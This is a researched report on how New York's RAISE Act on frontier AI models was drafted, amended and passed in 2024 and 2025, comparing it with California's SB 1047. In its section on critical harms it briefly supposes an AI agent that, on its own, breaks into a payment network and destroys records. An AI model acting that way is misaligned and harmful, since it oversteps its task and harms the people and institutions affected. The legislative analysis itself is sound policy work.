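# How New York's RAISE Act was drafted, amended and passed, August 2024 to June 2025

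## The bill and how New York makes a law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law about the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it in 2025, and both houses of the legislature passed it on 12 June of that year. The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added an article to the state's general business law and dealt only with disasters on the scale of a hundred casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Bores, who had separate bills on deepfakes and data transparency, told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* that this one took up an issue nobody else was really addressing.

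Before deploying one of these models, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan describing its tests, safeguards and cybersecurity. It had to publish the plan, with redactions for such things as trade secrets, and send a copy to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, put safeguards in place, and hold the model back if deployment would create an unreasonable risk of disaster. After deployment, the developer had to review the plan every year and report within 72 hours any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model produces). The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill gave private individuals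 no new right to sue.

### Which models, which companies, which harms

Computers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its weights. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called training compute, and legislators use it as a rough proxy for how powerful the model is likely to be. The RAISE Act set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to perform that many.

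A model above that threshold was a "frontier model" only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. Only the final training run counted, and the developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost. The two thresholds are equivalent at one dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price, the cost threshold is stricter, so at fifty cents a training run would need 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The amount of computing required therefore rises as prices fall, and the text contained no procedure for adjusting it.

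A model could also qualify through knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's output, until the smaller one can do much the same things. Distillation can take far less compute than training from scratch, so a test based on compute alone would miss some capable models. The bill therefore treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model had met the 10^26 and $100 million tests and the distilled one cost more than $5 million in compute.

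The duties fell on a "large developer", meaning a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A startup that had spent only $6 million, all of it on distilling a frontier model, would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties. The bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it would cover a California company that offered its model to New Yorkers. "Deploying" included a company's own use of its model, except for training, evaluation and compliance with the law.

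"Critical harm" was the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. The threshold was death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, which a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- Through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An example would be a model that supplies a small group with the steps it was missing to grow and spread a pathogen, followed by an outbreak that kills 100 people.
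- Through a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, where the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An example would be an AI agent that, while doing some routine job, breaks into a payment network on its own and destroys a billion dollars' worth of records.

These two routes left out many cases, including a cyberattack that a person directed step by step with the model as a tool, however large the damage. When another person came between the model and the harm, as with the pathogen, the bill attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

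### From introduction to a final vote

New York's legislature has two houses, the Senate and the Assembly. Both must pass an identical version of a bill before it can go to the governor, as the New York City Bar Association's glossary *New York State Legislative Process* explains. A member of each house can therefore introduce the same text, and the two bills are called "same-as" bills. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Bores's bill, A6453, as the same as Gounardes's S6953. Each bill then moves through its own house on its own schedule.

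The leadership of each house refers a new bill to a standing committee, a group of members who handle one subject. Bores's bill went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology, and Gounardes's went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, which has seven members. A committee that favors a bill "reports" it, either to the full house or to another committee. In the Senate, reporting a bill requires a majority of all the committee's members, under the New York State Senate's *Rules of the Senate of the State of New York* (2025). Bores's bill had to get through several committees. The cover page of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows that it moved from Science and Technology to Codes, the committee on criminal law and court procedure, and was amended once in each.

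Those amendments appear in the legislature's records as "amend and recommit". The committee formally gives up the bill, a new text replaces the old one, and the bill goes straight back to the same committee. The legislature then reprints the bill and adds a letter to its number, A for the first amendment and B for the second, hence the names A-print and B-print. Under the New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York* (2025), the member who introduces a bill keeps exclusive control of it. A sponsor who amends a bill must file a new memorandum describing how the versions differ, but the rule doesn't require the sponsor to give reasons for the changes.

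After the first Friday in June, which in 2025 was 6 June, Senate committees can report bills only to the Committee on Rules, which the majority leader chairs. Rules can also take a bill from any standing committee by referring it to itself. If the first committee has not reported the bill, that committee's chair must consent before Rules can send it to the floor. Gounardes's bill took this route. Its entry for 12 June reads "committee discharged and committed to Rules", and no earlier entry shows that Internet and Technology reported it.

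Every bill needs three readings before it can pass. The term dates from when someone read each bill aloud in full three times, according to a New York State Senate guide for citizens. Today the Senate treats the first two readings as complete on introduction, and "third reading" means that a bill is ready for its final vote. A Senate bill from an ordinary committee normally spends a day on each of two earlier calendars before it reaches third reading. A report from the Rules Committee, once the Senate adopts it, suspends any Senate rule that conflicts with it, so a bill can go from committee to third reading in a single day.

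When the two houses have identical bills with different numbers, the legislature uses substitution. After one house passes its bill, the other substitutes that bill for its own and votes on it. On 12 June the Assembly substituted S6953-B for A6453-B, which is why the RAISE Act became law under the Senate's number. Substitution works only between identical texts, so Bores and Gounardes had to match any change to one bill in the other.

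### Three days on the desks

The legislature can suspend its own rules, but the state constitution also limits how quickly it can pass a bill. Article III, section 14, which is online as the New York State Senate's *Manner of passing bills; message of necessity for immediate vote* (2015), requires a bill to be "upon the desks of the members, in its final form" for at least three calendar legislative days before either house passes it. A readable electronic copy at the desk is enough. Passage requires a majority of all the members elected to each house, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The section also bars amendments at the last reading.

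The important words are "final form". Any amendment, even a small one, starts the three days again.

The governor can waive the waiting period with a message of necessity, a signed and sealed statement of the facts that, in the governor's opinion, call for an immediate vote. Members must still have the final text before they vote, and under the Senate's rules a majority of senators must first agree to use the message. Both the waiting period and the exception date from the state's 1894 constitutional convention, according to *It Ain't Necessarily So*, an *Albany Law Review* article. The article calls the message the most controversial of the constitution's restrictions on how the legislature works.

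The RAISE Act's B-print came out on Monday 9 June, and both houses voted on Thursday 12 June, after the minimum three days. Another amendment on the Tuesday would have delayed the vote until Friday at the earliest, unless Governor Kathy Hochul had sent a message of necessity. The lists of actions on the two bills include no such message.

### Timeline

Bores told Tech Brew that the bill's first draft dated from August 2024, the month before California's governor vetoed a comparable bill, SB 1047. Bores sent the draft to all the major developers, received their "red lines" (marked-up changes), and did the same with a second draft in December. The first public version followed in March 2025, and Bores said it was amended in May and again in June.

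Bores correctly remembered a May amendment, but it was to the bill in the Assembly, where he sits, and not to the Senate's. Open States' *A 6453* (2025), drawn from the legislature's own website, dates the Assembly bill's A-print to 16 May and its B-print to 9 June. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) gives the same May date. The Senate first amended its bill, S6953, on 3 June, 18 days after the Assembly's first amendment, and amended it again on 9 June. Both dates appear in PRIA's bill tracker page, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, and in Open States' *S 6953* (2025). In late May, the Senate bill therefore still had its original March text, although the Assembly had already amended its own.

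| Date | Assembly bill A6453 (Bores) | Senate bill S6953 (Gounardes) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Bores sends a first private draft to the major developers | – |
| December 2024 | Bores circulates a second private draft | – |
| 5 March 2025 | Introduction; referral to Science and Technology | – |
| 27 March 2025 | – | Introduction; referral to Internet and Technology |
| 16 May 2025 | A-print | – |
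| 29 May 2025 | Science and Technology reports the bill to Codes | – |
| 3 June 2025 | – | A-print |
| 9 June 2025 | B-print | B-print |
| 11 June 2025 | Bill moves from Codes to Ways and Means, the committee on state finances | – |
| 12 June 2025 | Bill goes to Rules; Assembly substitutes S6953-B and passes it | Bill goes to Rules; Senate passes it and delivers it to the Assembly |

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and in March 2026 signed an amending act that narrowed it.

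## Where the bill came from

Most of the RAISE Act's original print came from California's SB 1047, the frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The definitions and main duties follow that bill, often in nearly the same words. New York legislators had proposed rules for advanced AI in 2023, but Bores did not build on them. He also pointed to promises that AI companies had made during the Biden administration. These overlap with parts of the RAISE Act and were useful to him mainly for arguing that it required little.

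### Earlier bills in Albany

Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, a Queens Democrat, introduced at least four bills on advanced AI in 2023. The first, A4969, dates from February (New York State Senate, 2023). It would have created a temporary state commission to study how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. By August the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Governor's panel to decide what role AI will have in New York* (2023).

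Two more bills followed on 13 October. A8105 would have required the collection of "oaths of responsible use" from people using certain high-impact AI systems (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8105A*, 2023). A8129 was a New York AI bill of rights (LegiPlex, *New York Assembly Bill A08129*, 2023), and it never left the Assembly's Science and Technology committee (Smith & Moses, *Enacts the New York artificial intelligence bill of rights*). Neither bill dealt with how developers train and test their most powerful models.

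The most ambitious of the four was A8195, the New York State Senate's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023), which Vanel introduced on 27 October. It would have barred anyone from operating a "high-risk" AI system in New York without a license from the secretary of state. High-risk systems included those that diagnose patients, drive vehicles, score credit or profile people for targeted advertising. The definition had no size threshold, so a small firm's credit-scoring tool would have needed a license.

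The secretary could turn down an applicant after weighing its "ethics, experience, character and general fitness". Each licensee had to set up an ethics and risk management board of at least five people, none of them an officer or director of the company. Every year the board would report on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely, with a plan for reducing each risk. The secretary could also suspend a license for 30 days without a hearing if a system was about to become "uncontained", meaning that so many people had copied its critical source code that nobody could control its use. Anyone planning to develop an autonomous weapon had to notify the secretary first, and the secretary could order the work to stop.

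The bill stalled in committee. Plural Policy's *Relates to enacting the "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act"* (2023) lists two referrals to the Science and Technology committee, in October 2023 and January 2024, and no votes. Vanel filed it again as A3356 on 27 January 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025). It was therefore already before that committee when the RAISE Act arrived there five weeks later.

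Both bills aimed to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and both called for some outside scrutiny. But Bores's definitions and duties don't come from Vanel's definitions or licensing rules. The RAISE Act had no license, fee or advisory council, and it let each company write its own safety plan. The closest match in wording is "meaningful human intervention", which Vanel used in describing autonomous weapons and which appears in the RAISE Act as passed. As first printed, the RAISE Act had "limited human intervention", so the match isn't evidence of where the bill began.

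Bores chose to address longer-term risks from AI. In May 2025, in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that most of his colleagues' AI bills dealt with harms already under way, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. His constituents had not pressed for a bill on longer-term risks. He guessed that AI would not rank near the top in a poll of his district, although people who learned of his background often told him that the technology terrified them.

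### What SB 1047 required

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and publish a safety and security protocol. The developer also had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control, known in the bill as a "full shutdown". Before release, the developer had to test the model and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

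Each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general a signed annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Employees who warned the authorities about a dangerous model would have been protected from retaliation.

Beyond its rules for developers, the bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee regulations and guidance, and had the state plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

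The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

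### What Bores kept and what he left out

MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), published the week the bill was introduced, pointed out that the bill's 10^26 and $100 million thresholds were the same as those in the final SB 1047. The bill borrowed much more than the thresholds. Its original print, on the New York State Senate's site, has the same four kinds of safety incident as SB 1047, beginning with a model that autonomously does something no user requested. Both bills price computing at average cloud rates at the start of training, and both let a court look past a corporate structure that a company designed to avoid liability.

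Bores had copied from California before. He told The Cognitive Revolution that an earlier bill of his, limiting employers' claims to inventions that workers make in their own time, followed a California law exactly. He said the tech industry supported that bill, even though it restricted companies, because they dislike having to meet different rules in different states.

| | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as introduced |
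|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same |
| Models built on larger ones | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Distilled from a frontier model |
| Scale of critical harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | A separate category of harm | No separate category |
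| Safety and security protocol | Before training | Before deployment; before training for a newcomer |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for employees | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Signed statement of compliance | Yearly | No |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Yes | No |
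| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | 5% of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, then 15% |

The lack of a shutdown requirement drew the most comment. National Law Review listed the absence of a "kill switch" among the ways New York's bill avoided the provisions that had defeated California's. The bill still required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, which might well have included a way to switch the model off, but it left that choice to them.

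Because New York's bill left out the state board, only the legislature could change its computing threshold. Under SB 1047, state officials could have revised the threshold starting in 2027 as training became cheaper or more efficient.

SB 1047 also made developers responsible for some of what others did with "derivatives" of their models, such as copies that someone else had modified. This alarmed supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the RAISE Act, stressed that the New York bill had no such provisions. The bill did not use the term, but it still required a developer's protocol to describe how its tests assessed whether someone could cause a disaster by modifying the model or combining it with other software.

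Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill omitted cyberattacks because the risk was "really already there" and "maybe that ship has sailed". A model that carried out a cyberattack largely by itself could still fall under the bill's clause on crimes with limited human intervention.

SB 1047 and the New York bill had the same main threshold of $100 million in training costs, but they differed on companies that adapt somebody else's model. In California, a company could come under the bill by spending just over $10 million on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. New York's main duties applied only to companies that had spent $100 million in total on frontier models. Commentators have made too much of the $100 million threshold as a difference between the bills. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) contrasted SB 1047,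 which critics called too broad, with a New York bill confined to frontier models that cost over $100 million to train. Bores likewise said that he had chosen $100 million to keep startups out.

New York's penalty rates were lower than SB 1047's, but they applied to the combined cost of all a developer's frontier models. For a company with three equally expensive models, 5% of the total is 15% of the cost of one, compared with SB 1047's maximum of 10% for a first violation. However, SB 1047 also let California's attorney general seek damages, which New York's bill did not allow its attorney general to do.

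### A reply to the veto?

By Bores's account, he drafted the RAISE Act before Newsom's veto on 29 September 2024. He told Tech Brew that he wrote the first draft in August 2024, and six months before that interview he had told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill had been circulating "since probably July, August". Press accounts nonetheless often present the bill as an answer to the veto. Government Technology wrote that the veto had in effect ended regulation of frontier models anywhere in the United States, and that Bores now hoped "to revive the battle".

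The bill seems to have begun as a response to the argument over California's SB 1047, which was most intense that summer. Bores said he first went through the public debate on that bill and accepted "probably" 95% of the critiques, then sent a draft to the AI companies. California's legislators were still making concessions in August. They replaced a proposed Frontier Model Division with the smaller board and removed the threat of perjury charges from the compliance statements.

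The original print also did little to meet Newsom's objections. It still selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Only the clause on distilled models dealt with smaller systems, and Bores attributed it largely to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output. The clause therefore probably entered the bill after both private drafts, and for a reason unrelated to California.

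Bores's record suggests that he would have tried to match California's law if Newsom had signed SB 1047. The veto left no state with a frontier AI law, so when critics warned of 50 conflicting sets of rules, Bores could answer that there was nothing yet to conflict with. He said that legislators from about six states with frontier bills were already comparing notes in a group chat. Wiener had since introduced a new bill, SB 53. According to MultiState, its first text kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster but left out the safety reporting. So in March 2025, New York's bill was the one that carried on the core of SB 1047.

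### The companies' own promises

Bores's standard answer to the charge that the bill was a burden, which he gave to The Cognitive Revolution, was that its safety protocols were largely in line with what the companies had already promised during the Biden administration. In many cases, he said, the companies were already following them, "if not to the exact letter of the law".

One of the two main sets of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) described the agreement as an interim measure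 and quoted experts who thought it lacked a means of enforcement.

The second set, from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, is much closer to the RAISE Act. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay below that level. They could withhold sensitive commercial information, much as the RAISE Act allowed them to redact trade secrets. By March 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all published frameworks of this kind.

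So Bores's claim holds up well for the safety plan and the ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous, but it is weaker for the rest of the bill. He also said that third-party audits were part of the voluntary commitments, but the companies had promised outside testing of their models. The auditor in the original print would instead have checked whether the company was obeying the law. Neither set of promises included a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident to a state official, or protection for employees who went to the authorities.

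Bores made a second argument from the promises in an opinion piece written after the bill passed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He argued that companies had failed to keep their voluntary commitments and were undercutting one another on safety. He imagined one company that spends six months on safety testing and a rival that spends three and launches first. The first company loses customers, so it cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one. A legal minimum would spare careful companies that pressure.

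The claim that companies already do these things is compatible with the claim that they can't be trusted to do them, as long as the failures are partial. A rule can require little extra of a company that keeps its word and still restrain one that is two months behind a competitor and thinking of skipping a test, which is the example Bores gave on the podcast.

The same piece also cites New York's own data security law as a model. The state set cybersecurity rules for financial firms in 2017, and in 2019 its SHIELD Act extended security duties to any business holding New Yorkers' data. Companies must run a security program, document it and notify the authorities of a breach, which is roughly the pattern of the RAISE Act. The 2017 rules also set a 72-hour deadline for notification, but the RAISE Act probably took its deadline from SB 1047, which had the same one and was the source of much else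 in the bill.

### The private drafts

Bores had more technical training than most legislators. He has a master's degree in computer science with a specialization in machine learning, and worked in technology for nearly a decade before his election in 2022. He spent almost five of those years at the data-analysis company Palantir, where he started as a data scientist and came to lead much of the government business. He later worked at an AI startup that used early transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. He told Tech Brew that the startup's products "were not that great" and that the company went under.

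In August 2024 Bores asked the developers to mark up his draft and look for weaknesses in it. After the second round, in December, he also consulted people in New York. In May he put the number of companies at "5 or 6 major labs", but in November he spoke of all the major developers. He estimated that he adopted about 90% of what industry sent him.

Almost everything known about these rounds comes from Bores, who had good reason to stress how much he had listened. He did not name the companies or the changes they asked for, and the 90% figure means little without knowing whether the other 10% included the most important requests. Companies may well try to improve a bill they would rather see fail, so their markups do not show that they supported it.

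He said the threshold of 100 deaths was "part of the compromise", which fits the change from SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties". About as many comments asked for more precise instructions in the bill as for fewer, and he took this as a sign that the level of detail was about right.

The consultation also gave Bores a reason to resist further concessions. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested a bill that would require a safety plan but have lighter enforcement, Bores replied that "this has been the compromise version". He called third-party audits and whistleblower protections "core" to the bill. The legislature passed it about five weeks later without either provision.

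### The case in the sponsor's memo

New York bills come with a sponsor's memorandum explaining their purpose. In the RAISE Act's memorandum, which MultiState quotes, Bores wrote that AI had "potential for unimaginable benefits" but that its promise "must be managed with care". He said AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He called these steps "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect".

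MultiState's analyst added a fifth item, "don't deploy unsafe models", and remarked that it seemed pretty important. It was important because it could keep a product off the market, while the other duties concerned what a company had to write down, check or disclose. Leaving it off the list made the bill sound milder than it was. In interviews, though, Bores discussed the ban openly and compared it to a rule that would have made cigarette companies act once their own research showed that smoking caused cancer.

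MultiState also quotes Bores as saying that the bill was meant to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". The bill's legal threshold was far lower, at 100 casualties.

Bores gave more specific evidence of the danger in his later opinion piece. He cited research in *Science* on how AI models can help non-experts understand how to make risky pathogens, and an MIT exercise in which students without a science background used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to acquire them. The MIT exercise took place in 2023, so it was available when he began drafting. But it had no comparison group of students using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots added. That matters because the bill covered only harm that a model had caused or "materially enabled". Bores said on the podcast that a developer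 would not be liable for an overview of bomb-making that anyone could find on Google.

His other main example was Hexstrike-AI, a tool for testing computer defenses. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it for attacks. Those discussions took place after the legislature had voted, and the bill did not cover attacks that people directed themselves.

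## How the text changed between March and June 2025

The bill that passed in June kept only two of the four requirements in Bores's March memorandum, the safety plan and the disclosure of major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published the week after the vote, reported that recent amendments had removed the other two, outside review of the plan and protection for employees who flag risks.

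The sponsors removed the outside audit requirement and the employee protections only in the B-print, three days before the vote. The A-print still included both. The sponsors also made many smaller changes between March and June, most of which reduced what the bill covered or required, though a few added to it.

The bill began with the same wording in both houses, as the New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly original shows. The later versions are easy to mix up because the Senate's web page for S6953 displays the A-print even under the label "original". The actual March text is in the Senate's PDF. After the vote, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the B-print clause by clause in *rtfb the raise act*, on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked where a clause about $5 million had come from, because the reader had found an earlier print on the Senate's site that didn't include it.

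| | Original print | A-print | B-print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in Assembly / Senate | 5 March / 27 March | 16 May / 3 June | 9 June / 9 June |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for employees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing that counts toward cost | All used in training | All used in training | Final training run |
| Distilled models covered | At any cost | At any cost | Over $5 million |
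| Large developer | One frontier model over $5 million, and over $100 million in total | Same | One frontier model, and over $100 million in total |
| Newcomer's duty before training | Write, publish and submit a plan | Write and submit a plan | None |
| Recipient of plans and incident reports | Attorney general | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Both |
| Yearly report of compute cost | Yes | No | No |
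| Exemption for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Preemption clause | Yes | No | No |
| Limit to models with a link to New York | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests cover loss of control and greater computing resources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known critical harm is itself a safety incident | No | No | Yes |
| Test records | Any assessment | Any assessment | Assessments that the law or the protocol requires |
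| New publication of the protocol | After any change | After any change | After a material change |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bill texts don't include reasons for the changes. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that some groups had offered "very substantive engagement" on his private drafts, while venture capital groups in California had declined to mark them up and later spent money against the bill. He didn't link any clause to a company. Those exchanges took place before the bill was introduced, so they can't by themselves explain the later changes.

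### The $5 million test

The first two prints defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The B-print moved the $5 million test to the definition of a frontier model, as a minimum cost for distilled models. A model trained from scratch already had to cost over $100 million to count as a frontier model, so the $5 million test only ever affected distilled models.

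The original print and the A-print counted distilled models as frontier models, however cheap they were. If a company spent $300 million training a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and then $1 million distilling it into a smaller model with similar capabilities, both would have been frontier models. The $300 million model would already have made the company a large developer, so it would have needed a safety protocol, test records and safeguards for the smaller model before deploying it. It also could not have deployed the smaller model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

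Under the B-print, the $1 million model costs too little to be a frontier model. The company can release it without meeting any of the bill's duties, all of which still apply to the $300 million model.

If a different company distilled the large model, say by training on its output, that company would have had no duties under any print unless it had also spent over $100 million on frontier models. Under the first two prints, its $1 million model would have been a frontier model, but without that spending the company would not have been a large developer.

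The B-print may still have covered the smaller model indirectly. Using a frontier model counted as deploying it, with exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating frontier models and complying with the law. None of those exceptions clearly covers using a $300 million model to train one too cheap to be a frontier model. A lab that kept the large model to itself and released only the small one might therefore have deployed the large one, and would have needed a protocol for it. A developer would surely have contested that reading.

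Moving the test could remove companies from the bill's coverage but could not add any, because every frontier model under the B-print had to cost more than $5 million. A company might, for example, distill one model for $6 million and 30 more for $4 million each. Under the first two prints, all 31 are frontier models, they cost $126 million together, and the company is a large developer. Under the B-print, only the $6 million model counts, which leaves the company $94 million short of the threshold.

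One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the minimum cost for distilled models was important for a different reason. Without it, the reader feared, a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models would come under the bill if an intern spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. But none of the three prints would have covered the fund. Its specialized models were not frontier models unless one of them individually used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so the money spent on them did not count toward the total.

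The change mainly helped the large AI labs, which MultiState noted often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The costs of such models are unpublished, so it is hard to know how many exceed $5 million. When Zvi Mowshowitz put the question to OpenAI's o3-pro model, its answer was that there were probably none yet, and that about six American companies besides the leading labs were likely to pass the mark by 2029. An AI model's guess is weak evidence, but if it was right, the distillation clause covered no existing model when the legislature passed it.

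The 2026 amendments removed both distillation and the dollar threshold from the definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

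### Counting only the final training run

The original print counted the cost of computing "used in training a model". The A-print kept that phrase and required the use of published prices. The B-print counted only computing used in "the final training run of a model", which is the run that produces the finished model. This excluded the smaller versions a developer usually trains first to compare data and settings, and any large runs that fail and have to be restarted.

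A developer might spend $60 million on final training runs and $70 million on experiments, all for one model trained from scratch with more than 10^26 operations. Under the first two prints, if the experiments count as training the model, it costs $130 million, which makes it a frontier model and the company a large developer. Under the B-print, the model costs $60 million and the company has no duties.

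The result is similar for a company that distills two models from another company's frontier model, spending $30 million on the final run and $35 million on experiments for each. Both are frontier models under every print because each costs well over $5 million. The company's total is $130 million under the first two prints but $60 million under the B-print, so it is no longer a large developer.

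However, the earlier wording didn't clearly include experiments. In a trial run, a developer trains a small model and then discards it, and it could have argued that this computing went into the small model rather than the one it released. The bill let each company assess its own costs, as long as the assessment was reasonable. So the B-print may have settled an unclear point in the developers' favor without changing the outcome in every case.

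In cases where spending on experiments would have counted toward the threshold, the amendment raised the effective threshold, especially for companies that spent a larger share of their money on experiments. A developer that divided its spending as in the example would have to spend about $217 million before its final runs reached $100 million.

The B-print didn't define "final training run" either. Developers commonly train a model on a huge body of text, then adjust it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. A company could have argued that the final run was only the first stage, or that it included everything up to release. The 10^26 threshold was less ambiguous because the sponsors didn't change its wording and it applied to all the operations used to train the model. Cooley points out that the amended law explicitly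 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that threshold.

The state also lost a way to check these figures. The original print required each large developer to send the attorney general its updated total compute cost every year, along with the audit report. Fines were a percentage of that total. The A-print replaced the percentages with fixed maximum amounts and dropped the yearly cost report. A company just above the $100 million threshold could have treated itself as exempt, and the attorney general would have had no routine report to compare with the company's estimate.

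### Companies training their first frontier model

The original print set requirements for a company that was not yet a large developer but would become one if its planned training run succeeded. Before starting the run, the company had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general. The protocol could leave out the two paragraphs on testing, since there was no model to test yet, but it had to describe cybersecurity measures and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

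The A-print kept the plan but no longer required the company to publish it. The company only had to send a redacted copy to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The B-print dropped the duty altogether.

Under the original print, a startup about to spend $200 million on its first large training run would have had to publish its plan for protecting the model before training began. Under the A-print, a state agency would have had the plan, but the public might not. Under the B-print, the startup would not have needed a plan until it was ready to deploy the model, which could be many months later. If someone stole the partly trained weights in the meantime, the startup would not have had to report the theft under any of the prints, because only large developers had to report incidents and it would not have become one until it had trained its model.

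The RAISE Act's definition of a large developer covered companies that train large models without earning revenue. Transformer praised this and gave Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a likely example. But after the B-print, a company that had trained a frontier model and not yet deployed it had few duties beyond reporting incidents. It would not have needed a protocol until it used the model, even internally, for something other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

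There was a case for dropping the early duty, because it applied only to newcomers, while an established developer could start training another model without filing anything new. But an established developer that had deployed a frontier model already had a published protocol with cybersecurity measures in it, and a newcomer might have had neither.

### Reports and redactions

The original print required developers to send safety protocols and incident reports to the attorney general, the official who could sue over violations. The A-print had developers send them to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services instead. That made sense for an emergency, but the attorney general would have had to ask the division for any incident report, and so would have needed a reason to suspect that one existed. The B-print required developers to report to both.

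These changes seem to have left inconsistencies in the text. The A-print required the division to share any "critical safety incident disclosure", although the bill defined only a "safety incident". The B-print removed that sentence, but its clause on access to protocols mentions the attorney general twice, apparently because someone added the new wording without deleting all of the old.

Companies could always redact the published version of a protocol. The March text permitted redactions for public safety or national security, trade secrets, and information that state or federal law made confidential. The A-print added the privacy of employees and customers, and information "otherwise controlled" by law. A company could perhaps have used the privacy ground to hide the names of the senior staff responsible for compliance.

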